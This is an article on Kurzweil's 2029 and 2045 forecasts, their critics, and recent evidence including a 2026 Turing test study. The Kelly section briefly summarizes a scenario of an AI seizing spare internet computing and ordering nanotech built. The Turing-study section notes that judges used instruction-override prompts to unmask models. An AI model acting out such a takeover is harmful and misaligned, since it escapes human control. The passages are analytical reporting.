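# Gary Wolf's 2008 Wired profile of Ray Kurzweil and his forecasts for 2029 and 2045

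## What the profile reported: a health regime and two dates

In March 2008 the technology magazine Wired published *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Pulls Out All the Stops (and Pills) to Live to Witness the Singularity*, a profile by the journalist Gary Wolf. Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, had turned 60 the month before. He forecast human-level AI, able to match people across the whole range of mental tasks, by 2029. Around 2045 he expected a much larger shift, the singularity, in which people would merge with machine intelligence and change would become too fast to foresee. He intended to be alive for both, so he followed a strict health regime that included some two hundred pills a day.

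The following account draws on what Kurzweil and his doctor wrote, and on other journalists' coverage of him in the same years, rather than on Wolf's text. Wolf later wrote *The Data-Driven Life*, an article on self-measurement that the New York Times published in April 2010.

Kurzweil had already had a long career as an engineer. According to *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a Fortune profile (O'Keefe, 2007), in 1974 he created the first program that could recognize printed characters in any font, in 1976 he introduced a reading machine for blind people, and he later built the first keyboard that could realistically reproduce a piano. He had also made some successful forecasts. A machine defeated the world chess champion in 1997, one year earlier than Kurzweil had forecast in the 1980s.

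### What "singularity" means

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in a conversation in the 1950s, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. He meant a point that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching, after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) tied the word to the creation of intelligence greater than human. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030 and thought it would soon end the human era.

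In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept the idea of runaway change but made people part of it. He defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he wrote that afterwards there would be no distinction between human and machine. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), an essay for The Futurist magazine, described how nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, would bring about this merger. They would enter the brain around 2030, add fast wireless links to its slow natural connections, and join it directly to computers. He argued that the resulting intelligence should still count as human, since human civilization would have produced it and its design would include a model of the human brain.

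Vinge emphasized machines overtaking people, while Kurzweil emphasized the two combining. Vinge did list close links between people and computers among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and thought that amplifying human minds might well be easier than building artificial ones from nothing. But his essential point was that something would exceed human intelligence, by whatever route, and he counted human extinction among the possible results.

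Kurzweil did not always use the word "singularity" in the same way. In a Q&A about the 2005 book, he called the merger a precursor and reserved "singularity" for the later point when people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. In an interview with the website Science Cheerleader, he defined it as the point when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by integrating with machines, which he predicted would happen by 2045.

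### Three bridges

Kurzweil worked out his plan for reaching that date with Terry Grossman, a physician who ran a longevity clinic in Denver, and they published it in 2004 as *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The plan has three stages, which they call bridges. Kurzweil dated them in a February 2006 interview with David Jay Brown, in *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*. Bridge one is present-day measures: diet, exercise, supplements and early testing for disease. Bridge two is biotechnology, including drugs that switch genes off and therapies that replace worn tissue. He expected it to mature fully in ten or fifteen years, between 2016 and 2021. Bridge three, about twenty years off, is nanotechnology, when nanobots would repair the body from inside. AI also belongs to this stage, because Kurzweil expected advances in AI and nanotechnology to speed each other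 up.

Kurzweil needed supplements only to keep him in good shape until biotechnology, the second bridge, matured, and biotechnology only to keep him alive until nanobots, the third, arrived. Whether his health regime would be enough therefore depended on his technology forecast. By the dates he gave in 2006, he would be between 68 and 73 when the second bridge opened and about 78 when the third did, ages that many men reach without any special program. If the technologies came thirty years late, he would need to live past 100 on diet and pills. He would be 97 in 2045, so he would need at least one of the later bridges to work in order to see the singularity.

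Kurzweil had reasons to doubt he would reach even 70. His father fell ill with heart disease when Kurzweil was 15 and died of it at 58. Kurzweil was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes at 35, and he told Brown that the conventional treatment made it worse.

How long Kurzweil hoped to live is less clear than the title of *Fantastic Voyage* suggests. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he said was subtly different from living forever. O'Keefe reported that Kurzweil literally intended not to die. A reviewer of his books with Grossman in The New York Review of Books also took their aim to be immortality rather than longevity.

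### The regime

Kurzweil treated his body as an engineering problem. He told Brown that he monitored fifty or sixty blood levels every few months and adjusted his program accordingly. O'Keefe described a diet low in fat and carbohydrates, with only about 2,000 calories a day, some 400 of them from pills. Every day Kurzweil walked three miles fast, lifted weights for twenty minutes, and spent four minutes on a $14,600 exercise machine. He drank a lot of green tea and took supplements intravenously once a week.

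Kurzweil's infusions contained phosphatidylcholine, a fatty substance that he told Brown makes up 60 or 70 percent of the cell membrane in young people. He said the body makes it slowly, so the supply runs down over the decades, and hard fats and cholesterol replace it. Cells then let nutrients in and toxins out less well. Kurzweil concluded that he could stop this one process of aging by taking the substance by mouth every day and by vein every week. He and Grossman had a similar list of remedies for each of the other processes they identified, and recommended attacking all the processes at once.

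Many of Grossman's patients arrived with spreadsheets, but he had no other patient like Kurzweil. In The Futurist's *Ray Kurzweil's Plan for Cheating Death* (2006), Grossman recalled that Kurzweil could say what he had eaten for lunch on June 23, 1989, how many grams were in each serving, and how many calories he had burned that day.

Accounts of the daily pill count differ. Grossman wrote of more than 200, Kurzweil told Brown 250, and O'Keefe gave 230 in the spring of 2007. MoneyWeek's *Ray Kurzweil* put the number at up to 210 when Kurzweil was 60, his age in Wolf's profile, and mentioned an assistant, a "pill wrangler", who sorted them. A May 2009 magazine article, *Two hundred and fifty pills to immortality*, gave a range of 180 to 250. Kurzweil kept changing the program, so the number probably varied.

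As evidence that the regime worked, Kurzweil offered tests of biological age, which compare a person's reaction time, memory, sense of touch and similar measures with the medians for each age group. By his account he scored 38 when he was 40, and 40 when he was 57. Grossman's clinic also found him almost two decades younger than his actual age. Kurzweil granted that people could dispute the validity of such tests. They are weak evidence because they come from one man with no comparison group and measure present performance rather than remaining life. Kurzweil and Grossman also had a book to promote, and O'Keefe listed a supplement seller, Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, among Kurzweil's businesses. The blood results are more persuasive, though these figures also vary between accounts. He told Brown that his cholesterol fell from 280 to about 130, while O'Keefe reported a fall from 230 to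 110. Either fall would plausibly reduce his risk of the disease that killed his father, but neither supports his remark to O'Keefe that he had slowed aging "to a crawl".

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates for the bridges, human-level AI and the singularity from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each advance to make the next one faster. He estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. He sees Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one stretch of a longer curve, which he traced back more than a century through machines that had no transistors.

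His favorite example was the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA in fifteen years. About halfway through, the scientists had finished 1 percent, and critics declared the project a failure. But the amount they completed was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into more than 100, so the project finished on time. Kurzweil thought most forecasters repeat the critics' mistake, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

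Kurzweil extended the claim from particular technologies to progress in general. He wrote that the overall rate of change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

Kurzweil agreed that nobody can predict which company or design will succeed. He compared technology to a gas, whose pressure and temperature physicists can predict very reliably even though they cannot follow a single molecule. The comparison explains how many unpredictable projects can produce a smooth trend. It is less useful for judging how long the trend will last, because molecules behave the same way from one decade to the next, while chipmakers face new physical limits, costs and customers.

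### How Kurzweil reached 2029

Kurzweil divided the problem of human-level AI into hardware and software. For the hardware, he estimated that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what all the regions of one human brain do. He noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. In 2005 the best supercomputers performed 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010 and $1,000 to buy that capacity by 2020.

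Kurzweil thought the software would come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were both doubling every year. Researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half the brain's neurons. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Engineers would learn the brain's methods and add them to their existing tools, rather than simply copy a brain into a computer. By the end of the decade, they would have both the hardware and the software they needed.

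On this schedule the hardware is ready years before the software, so the 2029 forecast depends mainly on how fast people come to understand the brain. Kurzweil's argument is weaker on this point than on hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out that he argued for fast progress in software without measuring it in years or comparing it with progress in hardware. Scanners that double their resolution produce more data, but understanding of the brain may not keep pace.

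Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and had bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil took passing to indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. That is a separate claim, since a machine might converse as well as a person and still fall short of people at other mental tasks. O'Keefe gave 2027 as the year in which Kurzweil thought computers would surpass people, but Kurzweil's own 2006 essay gives 2029.

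### How Kurzweil reached 2045

The later date comes from a calculation that AI Impacts reconstructed from the book. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ per brain times a population rounded up to ten billion. He then estimated how much new computing capacity the world would build each year. Spending on computing already exceeded $100 billion a year, and he thought it would reach $1 trillion by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each.

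| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Purchases of $1,000 per year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New capacity per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity as a multiple of all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

The left-hand column uses the low end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, which runs up to 10²⁹. Even at the low end, the new machines built in a single year would equal the raw capacity of all humanity. Kurzweil did not call this the singularity because he did not think it would expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He placed the singularity at the time when a year's new machines would have a billion times humanity's capacity.

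The hardware figures are steep extrapolations. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allowed about thirteen years for them, or one every five months. At his usual rate of one doubling a year, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore requires his stronger claim that growth in computing is "double" exponential, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. His starting point is also uncertain. In his questions and answers about the book, he wrote that by 2030 a thousand dollars' worth of computing would be about a thousand times as powerful as a brain. At 10¹⁶ per brain, that comes to 10¹⁹, a hundred times the figure in the table, and yearly doubling from there would reach 10²⁶ around 2053.

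The argument also relies on assumptions that cannot be established from trend lines, such as that capacity turns into intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and relied on the same brain research as for 2029 to provide the rest. He added that machines have advantages over brains, such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at peak capacity. AI Impacts objects that an advantage in some respects does not make a machine better overall. It also notes that Kurzweil compared the brains alive at one time with the computers built in one year, rather than with all the computers in use, though this changes little if machines last only a few years.

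The other assumption is that the singularity requires a billion times human capacity. AI Impacts found no clear reason why that much capacity should bring a profound transformation when an amount equal to human capacity would not. It suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. The date depends heavily on the multiple chosen. With the growth shown in the table, a threshold of one thousand times human capacity would put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s.

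Vinge's definition would put the singularity even earlier. He thought people could build a machine superior to the human mind shortly after they could build one equal to it, which on Kurzweil's forecast means soon after 2029. Kurzweil agreed that such machines would redesign themselves faster and faster. His two dates are sixteen years apart because of how large a multiple of human intelligence he required for the singularity.

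## How the profile and Kurzweil's claims were received

Direct responses to Wolf's article are scarce. Mental Floss' *Ray Kurzweil's Pill Habit* recommended it as an excellent profile that explained a lot about what Kurzweil expected, and noted how much of the article Wolf devoted to Kurzweil's health regime. It commented that Kurzweil, at 60, probably had some years left but was taking no chances.

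The debate over Kurzweil's forecasts was much larger than the response to the profile, and it was active in 2008. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted its June issue to the singularity, and a New York Times columnist wrote about it the same month. These writers were responding to Kurzweil's books and talks, or to the idea of a singularity in general, so their criticism was not about Wolf's reporting.

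### Kevin Kelly on experiments

In September 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, examined Kurzweil's plan in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He mentioned the 250 pills a day and the hope of living to 97, but not Wolf's article.

Kelly conceded at the start that he saw nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He thought it might well appear by 2045 or long before, most likely from Google. He then imagined that people recognized such an AI on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

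Kelly was arguing against a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organization that promoted research on smarter-than-human AI. In that scenario, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly used "thinkism" for the scenario's assumption that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone.

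Kelly objected that science also needs data that nobody has yet. No intelligence could find out how cells age by reading everything published on the subject, because the answer is not there. Somebody has to run the experiments, and in living things most experiments take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. Simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to check them against real cells. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he thought immortality would still take many generations of experiments on living organisms before experiments on humans could begin.

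This objection is strong against a singularity that takes two days, but weaker against Kurzweil's, which comes sixteen years after human-level AI. Researchers with AI help could run several rounds of experiments between 2029, when he would be 81, and his 97th birthday. But a trial that tests whether a treatment makes people live longer may take decades, so Kelly's point is still a problem for the third bridge and for any part of the second that needs long human trials.

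Kelly ended by predicting that the singularity would always seem near and never arrive. People would get their super AI, wait in vain for the instant benefits, and recognize much later that other, unexpected benefits had been the singularity. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) had already answered an earlier essay by Kelly on this theme. He said that the word refers to something like the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past from outside, and does not imply that anything becomes infinite. On that reading, a gradual singularity still counts as one, though it would be less useful to Kurzweil, who would be in his nineties by 2045.

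*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, divides Kelly's argument into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On the first, it argues that people often have all the pieces of a discovery long before anyone assembles them. The ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People can also recognize a face from very little information. In one study, half the respondents identified Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels. A smarter mind might likewise need ten experiments where people need a thousand.

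On the second question, the author proposes choosing better experiments and running them faster, in parallel, and on a smaller scale. Drug researchers already had a robotic system that tested 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. The author adds that medicine might be able to extend life without a full understanding of the cell, by repairing damage faster than it builds up.

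The reply answers Kelly's claim that AI would need many generations of experiments, since better choices and parallel testing both reduce the number of rounds, but it is much weaker on how long each round takes. A robot can measure how 1,536 compounds affect cells this week, but parallel tests will not show any sooner what one of them does to a person over twenty years. The author proposes chemical networks that imitate cells at higher speed, and accepts that real experiments would have to confirm the models. In a reader discussion of *Think Twice*, one commenter who thought superintelligence would matter a great deal similarly argued that the slowest processes will hold back the rest, citing particle accelerators, which have no equivalent of Moore's law.

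### Supplements as a distraction

Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for research into treatments for aging, shared Kurzweil's goal but disliked his method. Its June 2008 post *A Profile of Terry Grossman* commented on a Denver newspaper's article about Kurzweil's doctor. The blog put Grossman at the more ethical end of the anti-aging business, but it ranked what he offered healthy people below exercise and calorie restriction, and far below helping longevity research advance.

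Fight Aging! had made the case at greater length in October 2004, when *Fantastic Voyage* came out. *Seduced by the Dark Side* compared taking supplements to tinkering with the motor oil in an engine that needs major repairs. It doubted the tests of biological age that Kurzweil cited, but its larger complaint was that advocates who start selling vitamins and shakes tend to become ordinary health promoters, and stop putting effort and money into research that might actually extend life.

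One blog reader answered that the pills were only a stopgap. Kurzweil could also take pills and support research at the same time, as he did by backing the Methuselah Mouse Prize, an award for anti-aging research.

### Whether the curve extends to the brain

In IEEE Spectrum's special issue, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, denied that technology was accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes and antibiotics arrive, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computing develop. The comparison depends heavily on which inventions one picks, and a reader responded by listing dozens of changes since about 1957.

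Nordmann was more convincing on extrapolation. He pointed out that Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Other fields have no such plan, and a doubling in one quantity may leave the real obstacle in place. He gave the example of devices that send signals directly from a person's brain to a computer. They carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. But users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and removing that burden would require far better knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain events. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's use of trends in brain scanning.

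The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran raised a version of this doubt with Kurzweil in person at the World Science Festival in New York. *The future is now?* (2008), John Tierney's column in The New York Times, reported that Kurzweil promised a drug within ten years that would let people eat whatever they want without gaining weight, and solar power that could compete with fossil fuels on cost within five. Kurzweil also forecast human-level AI. Ramachandran replied that a thinking machine might be possible, but that the brain might prove too hard to reverse-engineer because it had evolved so haphazardly. His summary, "You can do reverse engineering, but you can't do reverse hacking," is repeated in *The futurist* (2008), a blog post on the column.

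Kurzweil answered such doubts with his usual example of the Human Genome Project, but it does not fully answer Ramachandran's point. The project's scientists knew how many letters of DNA they had to read, so they could tell when they had finished 1 percent, but nobody had a comparable way to measure progress in understanding the brain.

Tierney also gave Kurzweil space to answer the critics in IEEE Spectrum, and *The Post-Humans Among Us* (2008) quotes a more relevant argument from his reply. Kurzweil accused the critics of not having read his book, then argued that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain must be at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. He said the cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic pattern a few billion times with some random variation. The blogger replied that the cerebellum is a poor guide to conscious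 thought, that much of the brain's development depends on processes outside the genome, and that even a complete recipe for making a brain would not explain how it works.

The last of these replies is the most damaging, because a short set of instructions limits how much design information a brain can contain, but not how long people will take to understand the result. When the biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument in 2010, Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he said he had never claimed otherwise, and still held that the genome's size shows roughly how complex the brain is.

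John Horgan, a science journalist, thought recent research counted against Kurzweil's forecasts. In the 2008 special issue, he had called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In 2010, a long, friendly New York Times article on Kurzweil provoked him to write *Singularity Schtick* for Scientific American. He wrote that geneticists and neuroscientists had spent a decade or two discovering deeper levels of complexity, which had delayed medical applications. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, geneticists still barely knew where to look for the roots of common diseases, and attempts to treat Alzheimer's had mostly failed. This weakened Kurzweil's genome example, because sequencing had kept to his predicted curve but medical advances had not followed. Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own forecasts or was just using them to sell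 books and supplements, but he gave no evidence.

The best-known exchange came in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the three ways to get the software are to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, but they expected progress to slow. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand.

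In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained, as he had in 2008, that his critic had apparently not read the book. Allen cited only an essay from 2001. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, Kurzweil gave one of his reasons for expecting software to keep up. He said machines will be able to read and improve their own source code in an accelerating cycle, and one machine can pass on what it has learned to another by copying. That could explain rapid progress once machines are good programmers, but it does not show how people would build the first such machine, which was the step Allen doubted.

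In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) gave a different answer to the complexity brake. He argued that scanners let people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it works. This is the second of the three routes to the software. The third, writing it from scratch, avoids the brake altogether, because engineers who do not imitate the brain need not wait for neuroscience. The brake is therefore a stronger argument against Kurzweil's account of how human-level AI would arrive than against his date.

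### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often pointed to his past successes, and by 2010 people could check the detailed predictions about life in 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In January 2010 a blogger, Michael Anissimov, listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

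In October he published a full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), by which time the number of predictions had risen to 147. King (2011), in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, quotes the result: 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that Kurzweil has cited ever since. *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu's review of forecasters' records, notes that other people often repeat the figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. AI for Good, a United Nations platform, gives a stronger version of the claim, reporting Kurzweil as saying that 86 percent were correct "to the year". By his own count, at most 78 percent could have been, because he marked only that share entirely correct.

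John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, thought the scores meant little because the predictions were so hard to prove wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he gave the example of Kurzweil's 2005 statement that computers would disappear by 2010. It was false if read literally, but if it meant only that small devices would take over many of a computer's functions, it was already true in 2005, when smartphones and pocket computers were on sale. Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and insisted that they were. According to a 2008 market survey, they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6 percent of the rest of the chip market, by 2015. When critics said that hardly anyone wore glasses that projected images into the eye, Kurzweil replied that some such displays existed and that he had never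 said they would be common.

Rennie chose his own examples, which leaves him open to Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out the failures. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford, dealt with that problem by having volunteers judge all the predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in random order. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false, with a midpoint for "cannot decide". Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told the volunteers not to mark a prediction down for being trivial or give vague wording the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it and profited from it. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to judge.

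Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
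| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the judgments they made. Most of the remainder is "cannot decide" in the volunteers' rows and "partially correct" in Kurzweil's.

Part of the gap comes from how scorers count predictions. The first four rows cover the same predictions from one book, yet the total ranges from 108 to 172. If one prediction fails and three others depended on it, a scorer can record one failure or four. Readers of Armstrong's results also suggested that the volunteers might not know the latest technology, while Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it was. The volunteers for 2009 were not a random sample, since they came largely from two online forums interested in the future. None of this seems enough to explain the difference between 42 and 86 percent.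 According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes did his own check and also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30 percent accuracy was much better than chance for predictions this specific, but when readers asked what chance would be, he admitted he had no decent way to calculate it. Nobody had scored another forecaster's predictions from 1999 in the same way, so the percentages measure how often Kurzweil was right but not whether he did better than his rivals.

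Kurzweil's types of error may be a better guide to his forecasts for 2029 and 2045 than his overall scores. In the 2019 round, the volunteers unanimously judged five predictions false, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote contact, such as phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images. In 2020, one reader of the earlier results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. That pattern would make his forecast for AI more credible than his forecast for life extension. Some readers also suspected that he often predicted the right developments but got the dates wrong. Armstrong proposed scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything was taking twice as long as he expected.

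## The 2029 forecast as it stands in December 2026

Nobody can judge Kurzweil's 2029 forecast yet. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, he still holds to a date of around 2029. By that month, machines had come much closer to passing the Turing test than to matching people at every kind of mental work, though Kurzweil had expected them to do both at the same time.

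### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil bet against Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, left most of its details open, so the bet needed its own rules. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third from the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials. The people and the computer may invent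 life stories.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The ranking is probably the harder condition. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, and each guessed which one was the machine and ranked them at random, the computer would pass on the judges' verdict about 84 percent of the time and on the ranking about 56 percent of the time.

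Kapor thought this a very high bar, writing in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil did not try to lower the bar. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he posted a transcript and found the program lacking. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

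### The 2026 Turing test study

Much better evidence came in May 2026, when the journal PNAS published *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a study by two cognitive scientists (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then said which was the person. A judge who could not tell them apart would pick the machine half the time. The judges and the people they chatted with were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, each limited to five minutes.

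The researchers told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them some recent news and details about the experiment. They also gave some the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

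| How often judges picked the machine as the human | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

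Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona instructions do not undermine the result, because every program needs some instructions and developers could train the same behavior into a model. They concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

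The study satisfies the usual textbook version of the test, but its conditions differ greatly from those of the bet. Judges in the longest games had fifteen minutes to split between two conversations, while the bet gives two hours to each candidate. A typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages. The study's judges were members of the public with no reward for being right, whereas Kapor or his representative will help choose the judges for the bet.

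It is unclear how much the extra time would help the judges. Llama's score among Prolific participants was nine points lower in the fifteen-minute games than in the short ones, but that difference could be due to chance. How the judges used their time may matter more. They made small talk in 61 percent of the short games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything before. A skilled judge with two hours could try these tactics many times. Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert judges, and tests lasting an hour or more, to future research.

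However, the models in the study were old by December 2026, and the bet allows three more years of progress. Forecasters have mostly favored Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a public question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks specifically about the bet. Its 525 forecasters gave an AI an 85 percent chance of passing, though that figure is undated and may have changed since. A smaller group of 175 expected an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That date is close to the bet's deadline, which is harder to reconcile with odds as high as 85 percent.

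Winning the bet would not settle whether AI had reached human level. The judges in San Diego mostly based their choices on a witness's writing style, conversational flow or personality, rather than its intelligence. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes like a person, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Judges also picked ELIZA and GPT-4o as the human about equally often, although GPT-4o is a far more capable program.

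OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observes that the "popular conception of the Turing test" went "whooshing by" and that daily life carried on much as before.

### What AI can and cannot do in late 2026

Kurzweil's larger claim is that AI will match people across all mental tasks. AI already matches people in some skilled work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news digest, listed two examples on one day in October. Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system did better than doctors on difficult cases. OpenAI announced that a security researcher had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a serious flaw before attackers did in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

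AI companies' own research is a more demanding test, because their staff use the models on real problems all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, the company's agents, programs that carry out many steps of work by themselves, completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks of this length that researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March.

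The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved watching over a model's training. They failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development". Doubling the success rate in seven months is very fast progress, but the agents do not yet match a human colleague, because they still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take that colleague an afternoon.

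METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a similar unevenness in November. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it, and in its earlier results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

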